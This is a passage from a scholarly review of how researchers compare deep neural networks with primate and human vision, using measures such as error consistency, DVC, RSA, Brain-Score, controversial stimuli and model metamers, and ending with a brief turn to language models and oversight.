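Gold and Ding (2012), in *How mechanisms of perceptual decision-making affect the psychometric function*, point out that an observer's sensitivity depends both on how the brain represents information and on how it reads that information out. Goris, Ziemba and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of choice formation and choice-correlated activity in macaque visual cortex*, recorded neurons in V1 and V2 while two macaques judged small differences in orientation. Both animals did the task well and had neurons that were sensitive to the differences,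 but the neurons' activity was correlated with the animal's choices in only one of them. This shows that recording informative neurons is not enough to know how an animal uses them. The result may not carry over to object recognition in IT, because V1 and V2 are much earlier areas and judging orientation is a different task from recognising an object such as a boat.

The assumed readout is easier to check for networks because their real readout is available. A network's last layer contains weights trained for its own categories, but Qian and colleagues replaced them with weights fitted to the experiment's eight categories. This was reasonable, since ImageNet's categories don't match those eight neatly, and it treats networks and monkeys the same way. A network's DVC therefore describes what a linear rule could do with its penultimate layer, and the network's own answers might resemble a monkey's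 more or less than its DVC suggests.

Averaging over 50 viewings also changes what "decision" can mean here. Suppose the two observers in the earlier example, whose shared and private responses have variances of 4 and 2, also have noise with a variance of 20 in a single viewing. The correlation on single viewings would be 4/26, or 0.15. Averaging 50 viewings reduces the noise variance to 0.4 and raises the correlation to 4/6.4, or 0.63. Two monkeys with a DVC of 0.57 might therefore agree far less on a single viewing. Averaging helps in comparing what the pictures themselves contribute to a decision, but it overstates the agreement that matters for predicting what an animal will do on a particular occasion.

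The weakest part of the comparison is its baseline, which comes from one pair of monkeys. Measuring that pair more precisely wouldn't show how much other pairs differ. Among the ten people who named silhouettes, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs, so testing only two of them could have suggested that people agree very little or very closely. If monkeys vary as widely, some pairs might agree no better than a monkey and a network do. The downward trend with ImageNet accuracy doesn't have this weakness, because it compares networks with one another and doesn't depend on the agreement between monkeys.

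Newer recordings only partly help. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) describes a large public dataset with 200 to 512 neurons from each of V1, V4 and IT, but again from only two macaques. The monkeys saw 22,248 photographs once each and another 100 photographs 30 times each. The larger set has no repeated viewings to average and only 12 photographs per category, too few to fit a reliable readout for a pair of categories unless researchers merge the categories into broader ones.

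No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison yet, and the 2026 follow-up comes from the same three researchers. It reports that DVC can be estimated reliably from choices with the numbers of trials that experimenters normally collect. Qian and colleagues had already proposed combining DVC from behaviour with DVC from neural activity. If monkeys chose between boats and chairs while electrodes recorded from V4 and IT, researchers could check whether the correlation estimated from the animals' choices matched the one decoded from their neural activity.

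## Where the two kinds of comparison disagree

Two observers can have almost identical representations and still disagree on half the pictures. Suppose each observer has only two units, one that tracks background brightness and one that tracks object shape. Each observer answers "boat" if its shape unit is above 0 and "chair" otherwise.

| Picture | A's brightness and shape units | A's answer | B's brightness and shape units | B's answer |
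|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | Boat | 0, 1 | Boat |
| 2 | 0, −1 | Chair | 0, −1 | Chair |
| 3 | 10, 1 | Boat | 10, −1 | Chair |
| 4 | 10, −1 | Chair | 10, 1 | Boat |

A and B agree on two pictures out of four, which is no better than chance. Under RSA, however, they look almost identical. Using squared straight-line distances, pictures 1 and 3 are 10² + 0² = 100 apart in A and 10² + 2² = 104 apart in B. The six distances are 4, 100, 104, 104, 100 and 4 in A, and 4, 104, 100, 100, 104 and 4 in B, so the two sets correlate at 0.998. The correlation is high because nearly all the distance between pictures comes from brightness, which both observers register in the same way but neither uses to answer.

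Two observers can also give the same answers when their representations differ. Suppose observer C has the same shape values as A, but brightness values of 0, 10, 10 and 0. C gives the same four answers as A, but their representational distances correlate at −0.56.

Linear prediction would partly reveal the difference between A and B, because it scores each unit separately. A's units predict B's brightness unit perfectly and B's shape unit not at all. But if B had 200 neurons, of which only 50 followed shape, and researchers reported the median neuron's score, A would look like a perfect model of B.

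Qian and colleagues simulated a similar case. They kept the task-relevant part of two observers' activity the same and added shared variation unrelated to the task. As they strengthened this variation, DVC stayed about the same, while RSA quickly reached a plateau because the irrelevant variation outweighed everything else.

The simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Real pictures vary in many ways that could cause it. In the macaque recordings, the objects varied in position, size and angle, which can affect the distances between pictures without helping to distinguish a boat from a chair. These differences have little effect on DVC because it uses the category labels to find the axis that separates the categories. This also means that a DVC describes only the categories that the researchers chose. If A and B instead classified the pictures by whether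 the background was bright, they would agree on all four.

### CORnet-S and the Brain-Score ranking

In 2019, Kubilius and colleagues used Brain-Score's neural and behavioural tests to develop CORnet-S, a network whose signals loop back as well as move forward. They called it "the current best model of the primate ventral visual stream".

Geirhos and colleagues found no sign of this lead in CORnet-S's errors. On cue-conflict pictures, CORnet-S had a slightly lower κ with people than ResNet-50 or the much older AlexNet did. The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, which has no loops, was 0.711. Across all the networks, κ with people was at most weakly related to any of six Brain-Score measures.

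This case is less striking than it looks, because the networks got so few of these pictures right that none could have come close to the κ between people. CORnet-S had also done well on the pooled behavioural score of Rajalingham and colleagues, so part of the disagreement was between two ways of comparing decisions rather than between neural activity and decisions.

A few years later, the top networks on Brain-Score ranked highly because of their behavioural scores instead. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) report in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* that the top two ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural tests. Brain-Score averages a network's neural and behavioural scores, and the behavioural scores are more spread out, so they affect the ranking more. For example, a network with a neural score of 0.35 and a behavioural score of 0.60 averages 0.475, which places it above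 a network with 0.45 on both.

Behavioural scores explained 95 per cent of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores explained 33 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two scores are correlated. If both percentages are squared correlations, the behavioural scores varied nearly four times as much as the neural scores, and the correlation between them was about 0.39. A network's behavioural score therefore predicts its neural score only weakly.

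Individual tests agreed even less. Among 80 networks with results on 69 tests, the average correlation between tests was 0.198, and some neural tests correlated negatively with behavioural ones. The tests also did not divide cleanly into neural and behavioural groups. One behavioural test measures how well a network predicts which of three objects people will pick as the odd one out. Its results were closer to those of the V1 tests than to those of the other behavioural tests.

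### More accurate networks

For several years, networks that classified pictures better also predicted IT better, which raised hopes that progress in engineering would bring better models of the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this trend has reversed. In the Brain-Score results, the best predictions of IT improved until ImageNet accuracy reached about 70 per cent, when they explained roughly half the variance in the neural responses. Among more accurate networks, the predictions got worse.

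Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with a second set of IT recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural pictures. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library. About 30 per cent of them matched people's accuracy on ImageNet, and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

DVC with the monkeys also falls as ImageNet accuracy rises, but the fall seems to begin with the weakest networks, where prediction of IT was still improving. Both measures fall above 70 per cent accuracy, so they conflict only for weaker networks, and the DVC evidence there comes from just seven of the 43 ImageNet networks that Qian and colleagues tested. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend lines through the best networks at each level of accuracy, while the DVC trend includes every network.

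*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) plots the networks in the Brain-Score database and finds that ImageNet accuracy predicts how well a network matches human recognition behaviour, but not how well it matches early visual areas.

DVC compares decisions, but its trend with accuracy resembles the neural trend, not the behavioural one, probably because Qian and colleagues decoded the decisions from neural recordings. The main division in these results may therefore be between recordings of monkeys' brains and choices people made, rather than between representations and decisions.

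### Scaling up

Studies of existing networks can't easily separate the effects of size, design and training data, because all three vary together. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the design, the number of parameters and the number of training pictures, which ranged from one per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet (a collection meant to reflect the objects that matter to people).

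They scored each network on how well it predicted neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT. For behaviour, they fitted a readout, as Kubilius and colleagues had done, and correlated the network's pattern of confusions with that of primates. They then fitted curves to the scores:

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 / C^0.06

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 / C^0.16

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curves give these scores:

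| Operations in training | Behavioural score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The neural score levels off at 0.48 on this curve, while the behavioural score keeps rising towards 1. But halving the behavioural score's remaining distance from 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested, so the prediction of near-perfect behaviour is much less certain than the levelling-off of the neural score.

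The behavioural score closely followed the networks' accuracy, so part of its rise may come from networks making fewer errors rather than more human-like ones. The neural score has a different weakness, because its tests for V1 and V2 used 315 pictures of textures. These contain no objects, so a low score on them is weak evidence about how a network recognises objects. Gokce and Schrimpf compared the areas separately and found that scaling improved the score least for V1, then V2, V4 and IT, and most for behaviour. The benefit of scaling therefore seems to grow gradually along the visual pathway rather than jump sharply between neurons and behaviour.

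Gokce and Schrimpf found that the match to neurons levelled off, but Linsley and colleagues found that it fell. Linsley and colleagues included newer networks, some trained on huge collections of internet pictures, but when they checked, they found nothing about those networks that explained the fall. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, design nor training data explained the differences in how well they predicted IT.

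Adding training pictures improved the scores more than adding parameters did. This doesn't contradict the finding that larger training sets did not raise DVC with the monkeys. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly varied the number of pictures from about a thousand to just over a million, while Qian and colleagues compared networks trained on about a million pictures with networks trained on many more. Any benefit from adding pictures may have ended by about a million.

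### Changing a network to match the brain

Experimenters can train a network to match brain activity and then measure its decisions. This tests whether making the network's activity more like the brain's would change its decisions, which trends across networks can't show.

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained networks to match recordings from macaque IT. This made the networks' behaviour more like people's and made them harder to fool with adversarial changes. The result is better evidence of a connection than any correlation across existing networks, because the researchers changed the representation themselves. But the more human-like behaviour might come from the added robustness rather than from the match to IT.

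Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which participants highlighted the parts of a picture that helped to identify the object. The researchers then trained networks to classify pictures while relying on the same parts. These networks made decisions more like people's and also predicted IT responses significantly better, although they were not trained on neural recordings.

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, tried a training method that a brain could more plausibly use. They gave each of three stages, meant to correspond to V1, V2 and V4, its own learning signal, whereas in ordinary training the error at the last layer determines changes throughout the network. The stages learned without labels, from short clips that simulated a view moving across a photograph. The network predicted the responses of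 neurons in all three areas better than an AlexNet trained on labelled pictures, and about as well as an adversarially trained AlexNet.

To measure its decisions, they froze the early stages and trained the remaining layers to classify ImageNet. For comparison, they did the same with early stages that had random weights and no training. They then tested the networks on the sets of altered pictures from 2021:

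| Network | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| New method, frozen up to V1 stage | 46.1% | 0.172 |
| New method, frozen up to V2 stage | 48.5% | 0.186 |
| New method, frozen up to V4 stage | 45.3% | 0.165 |
| Random weights, frozen up to V1 stage | 43.9% | 0.173 |
| Random weights, frozen up to V2 stage | 39.5% | 0.169 |
| Random weights, frozen up to V4 stage | 32.8% | 0.136 |
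| Ordinary AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| Adversarially trained AlexNet | 39.1% | 0.176 |

The network frozen up to the V2 stage had the highest accuracy and the highest κ, so a better match to neurons did coincide with more human-like errors. But the differences in κ are small, and the results table has no margins of error. A random V1 stage did as well as a trained one. The new method raised κ most at the V4 stage, but it also raised accuracy most there, which could account for the gain in κ.

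The adversarially trained AlexNet is a more useful case because accuracy can't explain its results. It was less accurate on altered pictures than the ordinary AlexNet, but it had a slightly higher κ and predicted V1 and V2 better. The difference in κ was only 0.011, however, which could easily be noise. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training did not raise DVC with V4 and IT, so a training method might improve a network's match to early visual areas without bringing its later representations closer to a monkey's.

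### Measures that agree on the same recordings

Qian and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to the macaque recordings, and the results mostly agreed. Pairs with a higher DVC also tended to have a higher RSA score, whether the pair was two networks or a network and a monkey. As ImageNet accuracy rose, a version of RSA that compares the arrangement of whole categories also showed the same decline.

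The agreement may arise because comparing whole categories helps to avoid the problem in the example with A and B, where irrelevant variation made RSA useless as a guide to decisions. If hundreds of boats appear in different positions and against different backgrounds, the average response to them should contain little trace of any one position or background. That leaves mostly the difference between boats and other objects, which DVC also depends on.

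Error consistency on these recordings pointed in the same direction. So choosing a decision-level measure does not by itself reverse a conclusion about networks and brains. Qian and colleagues call their comparison with RSA preliminary, and it covers only two monkeys and one set of pictures. It is still the most direct test available, because it applies both kinds of comparison to the same pictures, animals and networks.

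### What could cause the disagreements

The studies that seem to conflict differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Result | Measure | Pictures | Compared with | Networks' readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 comparison of 52 models | More data, more human-like errors | κ | Altered photographs | People | Own last layer |
| Qian and colleagues | More data, no closer match | DVC | Objects on random backgrounds | Two macaques | Fitted |
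| Gokce and Schrimpf | More computation, more human-like choices | Correlated confusions | Objects on random backgrounds | People | Fitted |
| Linsley and colleagues | Better classifiers, worse match to IT | Linear predictivity | Objects on random backgrounds, natural pictures | Macaques | None |

The 2021 study and the DVC study differ in every column, so those two alone are not enough to tell which difference matters. Other results help narrow the possibilities.

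The choice of measure matters most when the measure involves fitting many weights. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting* reports that networks of every design matched human IT equally well after training and fitting to the brain data. Fitting improved the match by 124 per cent, which suggests that the networks had many of the right features but in the wrong proportions. A network's decisions depend on the original proportions, so two networks with equal scores after fitting could still make different decisions.

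Yerxa and colleagues tested this more directly by limiting how many units they could use to predict each neuron, from 5 to 1,000. With few units, trained networks generally predicted the neurons much better than an untrained one. In V1, the untrained network came close to an ordinary trained network only when it could use hundreds of units. Studies that allow thousands of units may therefore miss differences that would affect decisions.

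**The readout** can change whether two observers agree even when nothing else changes, as it would if A and B answered from brightness instead of shape. In real networks, replacing the averaging rule with a fitted readout lowered the agreement between networks on edge pictures. But Gokce and Schrimpf also used a fitted readout, and their behavioural scores still rose with scale, so the difference in readouts probably isn't the only reason more data helped in 2021 but not in the DVC study.

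**The pictures** may explain more of the disagreement. In the 2021 results, κ rose with accuracy only on the five kinds of picture that people recognised better than networks did. The macaque pictures may be more like the other 12 kinds, because networks can already separate their categories with high accuracy, which leaves little for extra training data to improve. If so, the two results don't conflict. The decline with ImageNet accuracy is harder to explain by the pictures, because it appeared with both pasted objects and natural photographs.

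**The difference in species** seems a weaker explanation, at least for simple recognition, because macaques and people as groups tend to find the same pictures hard. Networks trained with text resembled people more than monkeys in the sorting task of Zhang and colleagues, which could help explain why CLIP did so well in 2021. But BiT, which came second among the models listed earlier, learned only from labelled pictures.

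The animals' task may matter as much as their species. In most benchmarks, the monkeys only watched pictures, while the people had to name or match objects. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, a conference abstract, describes recordings from 155 sites in one macaque and 109 in another, taken both during passive viewing and while the animals told objects apart. According to its title, the demands of the task made networks match IT less well. Benchmarks based on passive viewing may therefore overstate how closely networks resemble a brain that is making a decision.

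Accuracy probably explains much of the contrast between behavioural and neural trends. A gain in accuracy can raise κ by raising its upper limit, and the behavioural score in Gokce and Schrimpf's study closely tracked accuracy. Linear predictivity and RSA don't depend on accuracy in this way, because they don't use a network's answers. But accuracy isn't the only influence on κ, as the two versions of Claude Opus showed on silhouettes.

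Calculating DVC from people's choices would be a good way to separate the effect of accuracy from other factors. Researchers can't do this directly with the 2021 answers, because the method works only for choices between two options and the participants had 16. They would need a new experiment in which people and networks choose between two categories at a time, with pictures hard enough that both make many errors.

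## Whether agreement in decisions shows a shared strategy

Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since Quicksort and Mergesort return the same list by different methods. They interpret a κ of zero as a sign of independent strategies, a positive κ as a sign of similar ones and a negative κ as a sign of opposite ones. However, two observers with the same strategy can have a low κ if their answers are noisy, and two with different strategies can have a fairly high κ if the same pictures are hard for both.

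### Observers who disagree with themselves

A person who sees the same blurred picture twice may name it correctly the first time and wrongly the second. Suppose someone goes through a set of pictures twice and gets 75 per cent right each time, with 63 per cent right both times and 13 per cent wrong both times. The two sittings agree on 76 per cent of the pictures, while accuracy alone would produce agreement on 62.5 per cent, so this person's κ with themselves is 0.36. Another person with the same strategy and the same amount of noise would also have a κ of 0.36 with the first, which is the highest score these two people could expect.

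A network usually gives the same answer every time, so only the person's noise matters when the two are compared. If they are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their records of right and wrong answers, so noise limits κ as it limits other correlations. With a reliability of 0.36 for the person and 1 for the network, the limit is √(0.36 × 1), or 0.6. A κ of 0.3 would then be half the maximum.

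To measure self-consistency, researchers have to show people some of the pictures twice. Participants in the 2020 study saw each altered picture only once, but their agreement with one another gives a rough minimum, because people can't agree with one another more than their own noise allows. Their κ averaged 0.331 on cue-conflict pictures, so a typical person's κ with themselves must have been at least about 0.33. For a network of equal accuracy, the limit set by noise was therefore at least √0.33, or 0.57. ResNet-50's κ with people was 0.068, so noise can't be the main reason for the low score. The gap in accuracy matters much more, since it kept κ below about 0.12.

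### The same errors by different methods

Suppose half the pictures in a test are easy and half are hard. A person and a classifier each get 95 per cent of the easy pictures right and 55 per cent of the hard ones. Within each half their errors are independent, so the classifier is as likely to miss a hard picture that the person got right as one that the person missed.

| Pictures | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
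|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Hard half | 30.25% | 20.25% | 50.5% |
| All | 60.25% | 10.25% | 70.5% |

Both observers have an overall accuracy of 75 per cent, so the expected agreement is again 62.5 per cent and κ is 0.08/0.375, or about 0.21. ResNet-50's average κ with people in the 2021 comparison was also 0.21. Yet these two imaginary observers share only a difficulty with the same half of the pictures. Perhaps those pictures are dark, which would make objects harder to recognise by almost any method.

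Calculating κ separately for each half would give 0 and expose the problem. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues similarly calculated κ separately for each level of distortion. But pictures at the same level still differ in other ways, such as the size of the object, and researchers can only separate pictures by the kinds of difficulty they have thought of.

Shared difficulty can still help an overseer find errors. In this example, 90 per cent of the classifier's errors are on the hard, dark pictures, so an overseer who checked all of those would catch most of the errors, even though κ is low and the methods may be quite different. A difference in method that doesn't show up on the test pictures is more dangerous.

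Suppose one classifier distinguishes boats from cars by their shape and another by the background. In 90 clear photographs, every boat is on water and every car is on a road, so both classifiers label them all correctly. Both also mistake ten boats in thick fog for cars. Their answers are identical, so their κ is 1. If an experimenter then pastes the boats from the clear photographs onto roads and the cars onto water, the classifiers disagree on all 90. One of these edited pictures is enough to reveal the difference in strategy, whereas adding thousands more ordinary photographs would not reveal it.

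A network may use a cue that people cannot see. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces that the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network might be more accurate than one that used the animals' appearance, and so agree with people more often, even though its strategy is less like theirs. Agreement is therefore evidence of a shared strategy only to the extent that other plausible strategies would produce less agreement.

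### Can researchers identify the right model?

Comparing many networks with the same people doesn't solve this problem, because several networks may predict people's choices about equally well. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how often the usual method picked out the right network when they already knew which one it was.

They started with THINGS odd-one-out, a large set of people's choices of which of three photographed objects didn't belong. A network can make the same choice from the similarities between its representations. If its similarity score is 2 for a dog and a cat, and 0 for a car with either animal, the probability that it picks the car is

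e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) = 7.4 / 9.4 ≈ 0.79

Dividing all the scores by a larger number makes the choices more random.

For each of 20 vision networks, Avitan and Golan fitted weights that recombined the units of the final representational layer so that the network's choices best matched 4.5 million human choices. They then adjusted the randomness until the network's choices varied as much as people's. Two people shown the same three photographs make the same choice only about two-thirds of the time.

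Next, the researchers used one of the fitted networks in place of the human participants to generate synthetic choices. They fitted all 20 original networks to those choices from scratch and tested them on new pictures. If the method worked, the network that had generated the choices would predict them best. They did this 30 times with each network as the generator, for a total of 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data.

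The method ranked the right network first less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand choices, less than 50 per cent with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent with 4.2 million. More data brought little further improvement. The method is still informative, since guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. With ten more candidate networks, the success rate at 4.2 million choices fell to about 70 per cent. Avitan and Golan also tried the easier task of identifying only how the right network had been trained (with labels, without labels, or on pictures paired with text), and succeeded 73.7 per cent of the time.

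The main cause is that fitting makes different networks more alike. Suppose one network responds strongly to shape and weakly to colour, while another does the reverse. If people's choices depend equally on both, fitting will strengthen colour in the first network and shape in the second, and the two will make the same predictions.

The networks that changed most during fitting were the hardest to identify from their synthetic choices, which other networks often predicted better. This is probably because the fitting method penalises large changes. A network that had to change a lot to imitate people must make the same large change again, from limited data, to match its own synthetic choices, while a network that began closer to people needs a smaller change. One version of CLIP repeatedly gave the best predictions of choices that other networks had generated. The number of weights doesn't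 seem to be the cause, since limiting every network to 500 components didn't make the networks easier to identify.

Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks predicted people's choices less well. With the most flexible fitting, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human choices, and none was significantly better than all the others. Choosing a fitting method only by its prediction score would therefore favor the one that is worst at telling the networks apart.

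Avitan and Golan acknowledge that their percentages depend on which networks they compared, and that they tested only one task. Their simulations can't show how severe the problem is for neural recordings. In real comparisons, the true model is the human visual system itself, so it is not among the candidates. Success in these simulations is therefore only a minimum requirement for a method.

The result matters most for scores, such as linear predictivity, that involve fitting a network to the observer it is compared with. κ involves no such fitting when the networks give their own answers. DVC does use fitted weights, but Qian and colleagues fitted them to the correct categories rather than to the monkeys' responses, so the fitting could not make a network match a particular monkey.

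### Pictures that make models disagree

As one remedy, Avitan and Golan suggest changing the pictures. Golan and colleagues had developed a way to do this with handwritten digits. They take two networks and search for a picture that network A confidently classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3. They call such a picture controversial and score it by the lowest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, 1 minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and 1 minus B's probability for 7.

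For example, if network A gives 0.95 for 7 and 0.02 for 3, while network B gives 0.90 for 3 and 0.20 for 7, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the lowest of these, 0.80. The search begins with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept pictures that scored at least 0.75. People's judgments of such a picture can't fully agree with both networks.

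Thirty people rated 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary digits. Most of the nine models had learned only to sort digits into classes, and pairs of these models often assigned different digits, with high confidence, to pictures that looked meaningless to people. A generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture, predicted people's ratings best. On the ordinary digits alone, however, the models that only sorted digits predicted people better, so an experiment using only those digits would have favored the wrong models.

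In a second experiment, with small photographs in ten categories, a network that combined the two kinds of training performed best. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped develop the method, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others.

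Ordinary pictures can fail to separate models even when human answers are reliable. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks with the same design but different training, using people's judgements of how different two faces looked. No single network was best on random pairs of faces or on pairs ranging from very similar to very different, although people's judgements of the second set were highly reliable. Controversial pairs did identify a best network, which had learned to recover the settings a computer had used to generate each face.

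*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* extended the method to adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The researchers searched the outputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels freely, so that the pictures would contain object-like forms. They made 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of four networks, for instance as "lion" by one and "race car" by the other. Ten people judged each picture. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, while the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time.

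The average of 50 per cent was inevitable, because when two networks give opposite answers, each human answer matches exactly one of them. No network did much better than the others, and this is the informative result, because one of them could have. When the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one of the four networks, that network matched 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the choices.

The comparison is fairer with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks matched individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of a real gap, though the pictures were designed to make networks of the same general kind disagree with one another. Researchers can't search in the same way for pictures that would mislead a particular person, so people might have similar weaknesses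 that this method can't find.

### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

To recognise a boat in any light, an observer has to ignore irrelevant differences between pictures. A network layer ignores the differences between two pictures when both produce the same activity in it. For instance, a layer that kept only the sum of two pixel values would respond to values of 3 and 5 exactly as it would to 8 and 0. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks ignore the same differences as people do.

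Researchers recorded a network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph. Then they started with random noise and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage depends on that one, so the network also gave the new picture, called a model metamer, the same label as the photograph. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the same object in the metamer.

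People generally recognised metamers made from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. This pattern held for all ten standard networks in the first experiments. People also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels and from networks trained to rely less on texture. Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks that recognise speech.

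A network's score for predicting neurons was a poor guide to how well people recognised its metamers. Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a neural benchmark at the time of the experiment. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 and IT were not significantly correlated with how well people recognised the metamers.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. It therefore brought networks closer to people in one respect, but it did not raise DVC with monkeys, and the robust networks still differed greatly from people on controversial pictures.

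Other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers made from a standard network's late layers either, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Networks like those of 2020, which often failed on the same altered pictures, may therefore still differ greatly in what they ignore. This is another reason not to infer a shared strategy from shared errors.

Metamers can be evidence against a model but can't confirm one. A model that copied every pixel would pass the test, because its only metamer is the original picture, but it would not recognise anything. People might also have individual peculiarities, which researchers can't check because they don't have full access to anyone's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that this accounts for their results. Some changes to training and design greatly reduced the models' peculiarities, which suggests that recognition doesn't require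 them.

### Which parts of the picture matter

Researchers can also compare which parts of a picture two observers rely on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) took the parts of each picture that people had marked in an online game, ClickMe, and averaged them into a map. It correlated this map with a map of the parts that mattered to a network, then divided the result by the correlation between maps from different groups of people, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives as 0.66. A network whose maps correlated with people's at 0.33 would therefore score 0.5.

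More accurate networks tended to match people's maps less well. An earlier study, *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), had concluded that people and networks use different visual strategies. It also found that people's maps were at best weakly related to maps of what stands out in a picture, so the human maps don't just record what catches the eye.

The 2022 study also introduced a training method that penalises a network when its maps differ from people's. Linsley and colleagues found that this kind of training made networks' decisions more human-like, so the maps probably capture something that matters for decisions.

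But the maps are indirect evidence. People mark the parts deliberately, and they may use different parts when a picture appears for a tenth of a second. A network's map depends on the method that produces it, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that some methods of visualising networks have proved misleading. Two observers might also use the same part differently, for example if one recognises a boat by the outline of its hull and the other by the texture of the hull's paint.

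### Changing the activity directly

An experimenter can also change the activity inside an observer and see whether its answers change. In the network that has separate units for boats and water, the experimenter could set the water units to zero. If the network then stopped recognising boats, it must have relied on the water. A monkey's neurons are harder to control, but researchers can stimulate small groups of them with an electric current.

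*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used networks whose units form a spatial map like that of the cortex. The researchers simulated how a current would spread through this map, used the simulation to choose where to stimulate, and matched those places to sites in the brains of two macaques. Stimulating these sites during a recognition task significantly changed what the animals reported. This is a more demanding test than agreement on pictures, because the model had to predict the effect of a current rather than a picture. But a model might predict this effect because its layout is right, even if it gets from image to answer in a different way than the brain does.

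Another test is whether a network can be used to control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, a conference abstract, compares ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. The two predicted IT responses to natural pictures almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to make pictures meant to change a recording site's firing by specific amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The adversarially trained network's pictures changed the firing precisely and predictably, and the two networks differed greatly in this ability.

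*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes a wider evaluation that also found that good prediction did not guarantee control. Some networks that could not produce effective pictures could still predict which of the other networks' pictures would work. One possible explanation is that features often occur together in natural pictures. If a neuron responds to hulls, and hulls usually appear with water, a network can predict the neuron's response well from the water. A new picture with more water and no hull would not excite the neuron. These experiments measure neurons rather than choices, but the difficulty is the same as with the two classifiers that used shape and background.

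### Prediction scores or controlled experiments?

In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network could predict people's errors and brain activity over large sets of pictures by using features that people ignore but that accompany the ones people use. They were criticizing researchers in the field, who often described networks as the best models of human vision because they made the best predictions of this kind. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to test specific hypotheses by varying one property at a time, as experimental psychologists do. They also argued that networks explained almost none of the findings from such experiments.

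Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, agree that a good vision model should account for designed experiments, but want it to account for natural conditions too. They point out that, unlike psychological theories, networks perform visual tasks and make testable predictions for any picture. As their title suggests, one network's failure counts against the hypothesis it expresses, not against networks in general. The builders of Brain-Score also replied, defending public benchmarks and describing how they were adding new comparisons with people.

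Bowers and colleagues are right that a high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence about strategy. CORnet-S, for example, was built to do well on Brain-Score, but its errors on cue-conflict pictures were no more human-like than ResNet-50's. The reply also has a weakness, because if researchers can answer every failure by building another network, it is hard to see what result would count against the whole approach.

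Varying one property at a time only tests hypotheses that somebody has already had. An experimenter who suspected that a network relied on backgrounds could paste boats onto roads, but might never think to test for traces left by a camera. A search for controversial pictures doesn't need such a guess, because it looks for any picture on which two models give different answers. It still produces a designed experiment, in which at least one of the models must be wrong. But it can't reveal a cue that all the models share, because they would never disagree about it.

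## Language models and what an overseer can infer

Researchers can compare language models with people in the same way that they compare image classifiers with people, but a model that writes its own answer can be wrong in countless ways, whereas a classifier with 16 categories can be wrong about a picture in only 15. Two language models may therefore give very different wrong answers to the same question, and error consistency (κ) would still count them as agreeing.

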